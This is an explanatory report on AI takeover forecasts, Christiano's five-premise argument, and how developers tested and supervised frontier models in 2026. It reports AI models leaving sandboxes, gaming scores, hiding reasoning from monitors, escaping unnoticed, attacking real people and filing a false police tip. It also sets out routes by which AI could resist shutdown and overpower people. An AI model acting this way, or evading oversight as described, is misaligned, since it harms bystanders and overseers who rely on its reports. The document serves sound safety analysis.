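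Forecasts made one year ahead for the end of 2025 were more accurate than this record suggests. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath was within a percentage point of the actual score. Forecasters were also close on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. Their larger errors were again underestimates. They expected a score of 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low.

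### From benchmarks to takeoff

Todd attributes the underestimates to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Because the underestimates share a cause, they are weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of independent errors would be. Todd's forecasts became more accurate after a correction for that mistake.

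This record is a good reason to extend recent trends and to distrust predictions that progress is about to slow. But a takeoff, in which AI research accelerates rapidly once AI does it, would also require research done by AI alone to yield faster progress than research in which AI assists people. No benchmark score from 2025 or 2026 can show that it would. A forecaster who expected FrontierMath to reach 94% could still be wrong about how many chips an automated researcher needs.

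The AI Futures Project's record supports only part of its case. Its original scenario was too fast overall, but its corrections in December 2025 moved its dates too late, given the coding progress that followed. Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to late 2029 and then to 2027 in 19 months, though these dates were not all for the same milestone. A careful forecaster should revise often when the evidence changes, but changes this large show how little the available data constrain the date.

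Kokotajlo's earlier essay, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), correctly anticipated chatbots, models that write out their reasoning, and AI agents. He was less successful on politics and society, where the large rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that this pattern is typical of the best AI forecasters, whose methods work well for capabilities but poorly for politics, economics and culture. *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* similarly credits people who predicted rapid improvement in AI, but finds little sign so far of the social transformation they also predicted.

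A takeoff is partly a technical event, so success at predicting capabilities is some evidence that a forecaster can predict one. But its timing also depends on whether companies get the power and chips they want, whether governments intervene and whether developers choose to slow down. The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic has already postponed a training run, and its chief executive wants a legal waiting period between models. If such measures spread and no SAR arrives in 2027, forecasters could disagree about whether the prediction was wrong or its condition was not met.

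## The argument that AI could overpower its makers within a year

Paul Christiano argued in November 2026 that an AI that outperforms the best researchers could escape human control, possibly within a year. He made the case in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and made modern chatbots possible. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, though he gave the lectures as a private individual.

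Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the president of the United States, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. His argument has five premises, although he does not number them himself:

1. AI does more and more of the work of AI research, and the research speeds up.
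2. The systems that result soon exceed human experts in almost every field.
3. Developers run enormous numbers of copies, which think much faster than people.
4. Training produces systems that pursue high scores, even against their makers' wishes.
5. Companies and governments do not respond in time.

If the first three premises are true, AI systems would be able to take over, and if the fourth is true, they would have a reason to try. Christiano discusses four ways they could gain power: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons.

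### Christiano's time frames and probabilities

Christiano did not use a model to produce his numbers, and he describes any such figure as a subjective opinion. The table lists the main figures he gave in autumn 2026, taken from his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), the lectures, Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

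| Date | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| 9 September | The same | Three years | 15% |
| 9 November | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" |
| 9 November | AI takeover, if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | Not stated | About a coin flip |
| 10 November | Sustained acceleration of AI progress | Not stated | About two-thirds, up from 50% two months earlier |
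| 16 November | AI takeover | One year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| 16 November | AI takeover, if developers take no precautions that significantly slow them down | One year | "Significantly more than" 10% |
| 16 November | Superintelligence, if developers do not slow down | One year | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" |

In the first lecture, he also called the risk over the next six to 12 months "meaningful". In the second, he spoke of material risk within six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

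Christiano's estimate for one year therefore more than doubled in ten weeks. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano cited as evidence the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

If a takeover within the year requires superintelligence first, a one-third chance of superintelligence and a 10% chance of takeover mean that about 30% of the futures with superintelligence end in takeover. Christiano's own figure must be higher, because the one-third assumes that nobody slows down, and on that assumption he puts the risk of takeover well above 10%. He still thinks superintelligence will more likely than not take longer than a year.

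Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a similar time frame. In September 2026, he warned that AI agents acting together could be capable of seizing the internet within six to 12 months (between March and September 2027) if companies did not spend longer on safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. This would be a narrower event than the takeover Christiano described, since a government could survive losing the internet, though it would suffer great harm.

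Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She qualified the claim with "naively" because it extends a trend without asking what might interrupt it. Cotra expects that systems produced by such a feedback loop could quickly develop new weapons and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Mother Jones, which quotes the statement, notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. Their warnings also rely partly on the same METR report, so neither independently confirms the other.

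### The 2018 case for a gradual takeoff

Christiano was once best known in this debate for arguing that AI would arrive gradually. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* disputed that a single system could go from unimportant to overwhelmingly powerful almost overnight. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it, and that this earlier system will already have large effects on the world. He therefore predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today.

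Most of the 2018 argument is consistent with the lectures. The essay stated that an intelligence explosion was very likely and argued only about what would come before it. Systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones now exist, and they have proved famous theorems and probably sped up Anthropic's research. A process can pass through every intermediate stage and still finish in two years, though people often took "gradual" to mean that institutions would have decades to adapt.

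The economic prediction is harder to reconcile with superintelligence by late 2027. World output has not come close to doubling in the past four years. If superintelligence arrived that soon and doubled output within the following year, the prediction would be wrong, but it could still come true if factories, laws and habits delayed the economic effects for several years. Christiano also puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at only one in three, so he can expect the 2018 sequence and still fear that it will fail without contradicting himself.

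Christiano has changed his forecast of when very powerful AI will arrive far more than his account of how it could overpower its makers. In Patel's 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi reports that Christiano now says the most obvious error in his past predictions was expecting slower progress.

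### How a year of growth compounds

Over a year, AI models become more capable, the world's chips can run more copies of them, and the same amount of money buys more work. At the industry's recent pace, the best model's ECI score rises by about 15 points a year, which corresponds to a time horizon eight times as long.

Epoch AI estimates in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) that the capacity for running agents on all AI chips sold to date rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Much of the increase came from newer chips, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), also by Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The testing company Artificial Analysis found a faster drop in one case, with GPT-6.2 Sol matching the overall score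 of GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task.

Multiplying 4.6 by 13 would count some progress twice, because better chips both add capacity and lower costs. After a year, the world could run 13 times as many agents of a fixed ability if the rise in capacity came entirely from chips that do more for the same money, or about 60 times as many (4.6 × 13) if it came entirely from buying more chips.

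More than 30,000 agents have run at once on Anthropic's internal platform. With the same share of the world's chips a year later, the company could run between 400,000 and 1.8 million agents of today's ability. It would probably prefer fewer, better agents. If next year's best model takes as much computing power to run per copy as this year's, the growth in capacity alone would let the company run about 140,000 copies.

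A developer can use the chips that run these additional agents to run more AI monitors too, so growth in the number of agents puts human reviewers at a disadvantage but doesn't necessarily weaken the developer. That depends on the developer having AI systems it can trust to watch the others. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”* reports that Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, which would force them to use AI to review AI.

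In his second lecture, Christiano said that, judging by progress since 2018, in four years the world could have billions of systems that outperform the best humans at everything. Starting from 30,000 agents, the number would have to grow about 13.5-fold a year to reach a billion in four years. That is close to the rate at which costs fall for a fixed level of ability, and other companies' agents would add to the total. But the systems he describes would be far more capable than today's and could cost more to run. His estimate is plausible over four years, but after one year the number of top-level agents would be in the hundreds of thousands or millions.

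### Whether research could speed up enough

Christiano's forecast for next year requires AI research to become fully automated very soon. In his personal statement, he cites an OpenAI prediction that the company might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months. His own estimate ranges from several months to several years.

He wrote that six months after full automation, the field could have made more algorithmic progress than it has since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. If going from full automation to superintelligence takes about six months, superintelligence by November 2027 would require full automation by about May 2027.

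The claim about those six months is very strong. At the historical rate of a tripling each year, nine years of software progress amounts to a little over 14 doublings. Fitting them into six months would require a doubling every 13 days on average. Even in the economic model in which each doubling comes faster than the last (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5), research would have to start at about 12 times its historical speed. A severe shortage of chips for experiments would make that starting speed impossible, however much AI labour was available.

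Christiano acknowledges that the evidence on this feedback is very uncertain, but he thinks it suggests that the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both diminishing returns and the shortage of computing power. He compares machine learning with mathematics, where he believes AI achieved more in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade. According to BetaKit, he accepts that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but argues that companies are also putting much more money and attention into it. However, extra money can add few chips within a year.

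Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Daniel Kokotajlo in November, is less convinced. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil's 20% covers about two years and Christiano's one-third covers only one, so they disagree by more than the difference between the two numbers.

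### How far current systems fall short

Christiano's evidence for rapid growth outside mathematics includes a benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Infobae reports that AI systems now complete around 40% of the jobs acceptably, up from under 2% a year earlier.

This rise does not by itself show that progress has accelerated. Going from 2% to 40% multiplies the odds of success by about 33. Under the logistic formula, on a benchmark with the same slope as ARC-AGI, that increase corresponds to a gain of about 17 ECI points, only slightly more than an ordinary year's growth. The rise does show that an ordinary year can turn a nearly useless system into one that employers could use for many jobs. But 60% of the jobs are still left undone, and agents did much worse on the whole research projects that Kirgis and colleagues gave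 them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, found that AI systems had begun to show some of the abilities needed to escape human control, but were still too weak in them to do so. It calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous", according to The Korea Times. The report came out in February, before Mythos Preview and the year's main advances in mathematics, so it was out of date as a description of the systems Christiano was discussing in November. If the finding still held in November, a prediction about the following year could still be right, but AI would have to gain the missing abilities within that year. Much of the public evidence of fast growth comes from tasks with checkable answers, which leave out many of the skills a takeover would need.

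### From high scores to a struggle for power

Overpowering people would take inclination as well as ability, and Christiano argues that the usual way of training AI makes the inclination likely enough to worry about. Developers use reinforcement learning to train agents to earn as much reward as possible. An agent may come to want the reward itself, or something that went along with reward during training, and may then seek resources, resist control or hide what it has done. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, so a drop in detected cheating doesn't necessarily mean they cheat less.

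Cheating on a test is still a long way from overthrowing a government. thezvi connects the two by arguing that the best way to score well on a sufficiently hard task may be to take control of the grading. People could take that control back, so the system would have a reason to control anyone able to interfere, first inside the company and perhaps eventually outside it. Christiano thinks that if a much more capable model began doing this, humanity could find it hard to recover.

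thezvi suspects that many people do not believe an incident could grow in this way, and lists several ones that end better. The system might get its reward and lose interest in further control. It might not attempt the plan at all because of the risks or consequences. Staff might notice before the damage became irreversible. All of these are credible, and so far AI agents have not tried to take over the world in order to protect a test score.

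When a developer runs many agents, however, it is not enough for most of them to behave well. If one task in a million led an agent to seek control of the developer, and the agents performed ten million tasks a day, the developer would face about ten attempts a day. A single agent would probably fail against monitors and well-behaved copies. Many copies with the same motive would be much more dangerous, and shared motives are likely when the agents are all copies of one trained model.

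Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well future systems would treat people, and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. Good behaviour today is some evidence for good behaviour next year, especially if training methods stay similar. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano discounts this evidence because systems can recognise a test and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. The same problem affects much of the evidence on supervision.

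### Access, institutions and physical infrastructure

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that intelligence does not by itself give an AI system power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment. A highly intelligent system with no money, legal authority or control of machines has very little power. People and organisations decide how much access to grant, and they usually want a system to prove reliable in minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more weight on audits, restricted permissions and other ordinary controls than on making every system's goals safe.

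They are right that a forecast that moves directly from a benchmark score to a takeover leaves out a step. Developers can let a system grow more capable for a year without giving it more access. But AI companies are among the quickest organisations to give their own systems access. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, which puts it close to the training of its successors.

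A capable system can also gain access that nobody gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Institutions can limit power only if they can enforce the limits, and enforcement is harder against a system with strong hacking skills. The objection is therefore stronger for a system whose developer has good security than for one that can reach poorly defended computers elsewhere.

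AI systems' physical dependence on people is a firmer constraint over one year. They need electricity, cooling, replacement parts and new chips, and people run the power stations, data centres and factories that supply them. If all these workers stopped cooperating, the systems would soon begin to lose their hardware. Robots are unlikely to replace the workers by the end of 2027. Erdil predicts that by then AI will control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

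Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator and former investor (not the Princeton computer scientist), thinks economics rules out an AI takeover. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he agrees that recursive self-improvement could come within a year, but argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre and that many competing AIs would keep any one of them in check. Competition could well slow a system trying to take over, but neither argument justifies his estimate of zero. A system could earn money, persuade people to fund it or use computers that others had paid for, and competing products may be copies of the same few models.

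AI's dependence on people matters less if enough of them cooperate. Some might help an AI for money or out of conviction, and others without knowing whom they were working for. Of Christiano's four routes, hacking and politics need no robots. A takeover in 2027 would therefore depend mainly on whether AI could gain control over people and institutions that already control machines. Christiano also expects resistance to break down there.

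### "Just shut it down"

People could try to stop an AI system by turning the computers off, but Christiano argues that a capable system could make it hard for them to agree to do so. According to Gibbs, he said it could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against one another. If a government took drastic action against AI, the public might not know whether the problem was AI itself or its abuse by the government or technology companies. Officials would then have to act without clear evidence or public support.

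Even people who understood the danger would have reasons to hesitate before giving up AI. Christiano says doing so is risky while other companies and countries continue to use it, BetaKit reports. A company whose own systems were compromised might also be unable to afford to rebuild them, according to thezvi's account of the podcast.

He had made a related argument on the podcast AXRP (2021). If people delegated most of the world's work to 100 billion AI employees and then discovered that things were going badly, they would have nobody else to do the work, and the AI workforce would be powerful enough to stop them from dismissing it. This scenario describes a later stage than 2027, because most work still depends on people, and a company that switched off its agents now would lose speed and money but could keep operating.

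Shutdown is therefore a good defence before a system spreads beyond its developer's computers but a much weaker one afterwards, so someone has to notice the problem early. Christiano doubts that current methods of risk assessment and governance are mature enough for that. Early detection is the weakest point in the defence, even if shutdown itself works perfectly.

Theft could also make slowing down difficult. According to Constantin, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If a developer paused because its newest model seemed dangerous, a rival could steal the model or the methods behind it and carry on. Christiano estimates that fixing these security weaknesses would take at least months, and possibly six to 12. If he is right about that and about the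 speed of AI progress, companies that start now would finish at about the time they needed the protection.

### Why experts disagree

Most people who worry about AI takeover don't share Christiano's view of the next year. Mother Jones calls the idea that AI could overthrow a government by May 2027 an outlier, and reports that the consensus in the AI safety community is that such extreme risks are a few years away. Critics outside that community dispute many of the premises. They point out that recent progress required huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue, and that better AI research may not lead to dangerous power. Still, some former sceptics have become partly convinced.

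The motives of the people issuing the warnings make the warnings harder to judge. Infobae reports that Gizmodo noted some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, but considered it cynical to explain the warnings by that alone. Christiano's position at OpenAI gives him little obvious reason to exaggerate the danger from its products. He may have some information that outsiders lack, but most of the evidence he cites is public.

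People also mean different things by losing control. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. thezvi reports that an OpenAI employee then complained that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. thezvi distinguishes a visible takeover from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A developer could pass that point while still appearing to be in charge. thezvi considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity will pass it in 2027.

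Much of the disagreement about the total risk could come from modest differences in how likely people think each of the five premises is. If each has a 50% chance of holding within a year, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 3%. At 63% each, the total is 10%, and at 80% it is 33%. Better evidence on the speed of automated research or the reliability of supervision could therefore change the estimate severalfold, even if estimates for the other premises stayed the same.

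## Developers' ability to test and supervise their models in 2026

In several tests during 2026, the newest models broke rules less often than their predecessors. But they also recognised more often that they were being tested, and some tests became too easy to measure them, which makes the good results harder to trust than they would have been a year earlier. Outside the tests, developers sometimes took months to notice that a model had done something it should not have.

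### Tests that the newest models outgrew

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was the hardest test of cyberattack skills it had designed. The first time AISI used the test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the network in just over five hours without human help, and GPT-6 Astra also succeeded, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

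The network had no human defenders, so the result does not show that either model could break into a well-guarded company. But AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes the hardest available test could be slightly or far more capable than the test requires. A developer deciding how closely to guard a model needs to know what the model cannot do, and a test it passes completely does not show this.

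METR's task suite has a similar ceiling, and raising it is expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Anthropic's best tests of models' ability to do AI research had also become too easy by August. When test scores no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, the company's staff have to use their judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's borderline decisions about its risk thresholds "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions turn out well, but wants the company to state in advance what score would cross its threshold for biological weapons.

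### Fewer broken rules

Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks could be solved only by leaving the sandbox, so a model that obeyed the rules had to fail most of them. The table shows how often each model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

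| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

With this many scenarios, chance would move a rate near 3% by less than one percentage point either way. The fall from 39% is therefore far too large to be due to chance, while Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 have effectively the same rate. Mythos 5.2 is better at security work, rediscovering 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, but it did not leave the sandbox more often.

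A comparison across companies also suggests that models do not simply behave worse as they become more capable. The security start-up Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat by gaming a task's scoring. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Astra and Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models in the world, so they should have been among the worst if capability drove cheating. Differences in how companies train their models more likely explain most of the spread. Anthropic also found its Sonnet 5 model less aligned (less reliable in following its intended values) than the more capable Opus and Mythos models.

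However, the ranking changes with the kind of test. Gray Swan also measured how often attackers could manipulate a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 2.3%, even though another Google model had the worst result for cheating.

AISI found that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which a model argues itself into continuing with its plan, more often than less capable Claude models, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Anthropic reported that its successor, Mythos 5.1, left the sandbox about half as often as Mythos 5 but was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Developers can evidently improve a model's behaviour while its capabilities grow, but improving one kind of behaviour does not guarantee that others will improve.

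Rule-breaking could become more dangerous even if its rate stays constant. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage when they succeed. The measured rates may also be too low. AISI's July 2026 study of cheating used an AI monitor to count cases, and the monitor may have missed some, so AISI treats the totals as lower bounds.

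### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. The figures for 2026 come from three different measures:

- Mythos Preview, in April, privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.
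- Mythos 5.2, in November, let the belief that it was in a test shape a real choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, as reported by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.
- A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of runs in an AISI study, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

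The rise from 32% to 43% is better evidence of growth than the jump from 29% to 96%, because Anthropic used the same measure for all four models. The 29% and 96% figures don't show a trend, since they come from different tests and considering a possibility is much easier than acting on it.

Awareness weakens a good result because a test can show only how a model behaves in situations like the test. Let a be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test. Then

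observed rate of rule-breaking = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model breaks the rules in 3.1% of scenarios and suspects a test in 43% of them. In the worst case, all the rule-breaking happens in the other 57%, at a rate of 3.1/57, or 5.4%, which is still low. If the model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios, the worst-case rate is 3.1/4, or 78%. A model with the same good score could then be breaking the rules most of the time when it thinks a situation is real.

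These figures are limits, not estimates, because they combine results from different tests and because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave as it would otherwise. How much the suspicion changes its behaviour matters more, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives neither the size nor the direction of that effect.

Other evidence suggests the effect is not always zero. When OpenAI told agents that a monitor was watching, the agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning, 凤凰网科技 reports. Anthropic and AISI also disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 after a serious incident in July. The possible explanations are better training and the models' awareness that they were in a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Because the two organisations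 with the best access to these models disagree, outsiders have little basis for attributing the whole improvement to training.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, makes the general point that a clean test result is weak evidence if the model could have hidden the problem. Anthropic accepts that a model's real-world behaviour is harder to predict when the model suspects it is being tested, and expects this problem to grow, as Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reports. Anthropic still rates the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees.

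A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation weakens bad test results less than good ones. In the July incident, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with AISI's test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

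The incident also shows that a model can mistake reality for a test. In a separate set of cyber tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If a model follows certain rules only when it believes the consequences are real, those rules offer little protection, because the model can be wrong about that.

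### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers can compare what a model does with the reasoning it writes before acting. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that this comparison is becoming harder to rely on as models grow more capable, NDTV reports. OpenAI is therefore also studying activity inside its models. Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies share safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

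Six months earlier, OpenAI had published a more reassuring result. Researchers from the company and several universities asked 13 reasoning models to change how they wrote their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. A model that cannot control how it writes its reasoning cannot easily hide a plan there. But the newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.2, and by a few weeks after Pachocki's warning the company had released GPT-6 Astra.

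AISI's later measurements support Pachocki. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, almost three doublings lower. A model that can do more without writing can leave more of its reasoning out of the text that monitors read. OpenAI reported a marked drop in how well monitors could follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and Google DeepMind acknowledged a decline for Gemini 4 Argon.

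AISI's May paper, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how supervision might get harder. AISI's follow-up study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

In one experiment, AISI told models to break out of a sandbox and measured how often they refused and how often they escaped unnoticed when they tried. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64% of runs. When it did try in the weakest sandbox, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 45%), about as often as an earlier model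 would have if it never refused.

Although the monitor in this experiment could not see the model's reasoning, it caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions. AISI considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### How long problems went unnoticed

The delays in 2026 ranged from about an hour to several months. During AISI's July tests, staff shut down the running evaluations within about an hour of a security alert, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. That hour does not include the time the models had spent breaking the rules before the alert.

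Anthropic took much longer to discover that its models had reached real systems during its own cyber tests. The earliest incidents date to April, but Anthropic began its review on 23 July, at least 12 weeks later. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day.

Also in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip did little harm, because the site marked it as spam. But the company did not notice for weeks, during which it was finishing more capable models. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

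The summer's incidents made Anthropic less certain about its models' behaviour, so it raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It has since introduced a system that flags some dangerous actions as they happen, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The system should shorten the delay in detecting the kinds of incident Anthropic already knows about, but an unfamiliar kind, such as a police tip, may still go undetected until someone thinks to search for it.

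### The argument from lag

Supervisors use tests that somebody designed for earlier models, and helper models, which are AI systems that check the work of other AI systems. If both are out of date by a fixed period, the gap in capability between them and the newest model is

gap = growth rate × lag

If a developer's tests and helper models are six months old on average, the gap would be about 8 points at Anthropic's earlier growth rate of 15.5 AECI points a year. At 1.9 times that rate, METR's estimate for the year to October 2026, the gap would be about 15 points. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the average age of a developer's tests and helper models.

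| Age of tests and helper models | Gap at 15.5 points a year | Gap at 1.9 times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 3 months | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| 6 months | 7.8 | 14.7 |

The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was about 8 AECI points. Suppose the newest model completes a task half the time, on a benchmark with the same slope as ARC-AGI. If AECI points work like those of the public index, a helper model 8 points behind would complete the same task about 16% of the time, and one 15 points behind about 4% of the time.

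This gap stays constant if growth is steady and supervisors' lag doesn't change. At the old rate, supervisors who are always six months behind stay about 8 points behind, however capable the models become. The gap widens when growth accelerates or supervisors take longer to catch up. After an acceleration to 1.9 times the old rate, a developer would have to cut a six-month lag to a little over three months to keep the gap the same.

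Some of the lag is easy to see in practice. Zero Energy took five months to build, and at the faster rate models would gain about 12 points in that time. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI found that when a company replaces the model behind its coding agents, the monitor remains calibrated to the old model's behaviour until someone updates it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) explains that the same problem arises when staff get a model before testing is finished.

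The main reply is that better AI also helps supervisors. A developer can use its newest model as a monitor the day it finishes training, which reduces that part of the lag to almost nothing. AI also makes possible some kinds of supervision that would be impractical for people alone. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find the four incidents in its cyber tests. At one minute per transcript, human readers would have needed about 4,000 working years. Checking work is also often easier than doing it, as with formal proofs, so a monitor need not be as capable as the model it watches.

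This reply is strong for work that AI can do quickly and whose results people can trust. It is weaker when the developer has to trust the newest model before testing it, because a monitor built from that model may share its faults. AI can also help developers write new tests faster, but models are still weak at designing them. Until they improve, developers will depend on people for some of the slowest parts of supervision.

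A developer can also reduce the gap by waiting to use a new model until the tests and monitors are ready. The model then gains less of a lead over them, even if supervisors work no faster.

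## Limits on how far capability may grow between checks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to make every frontier developer wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Anthropic's safety policy already treats fast growth as a danger in itself, and in November 2026 the company said it had met the policy's threshold. Meeting the threshold calls for more safeguards but doesn't limit growth. A legal waiting period would limit growth, though it would slow a runaway process far more than development at the present pace.

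### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic would meet its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if its progress showed a "dramatic acceleration" that probably came from automating research.

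Acceleration counts as dramatic only if Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in overall capabilities, so that one year brings the progress that would normally take two. The rate must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

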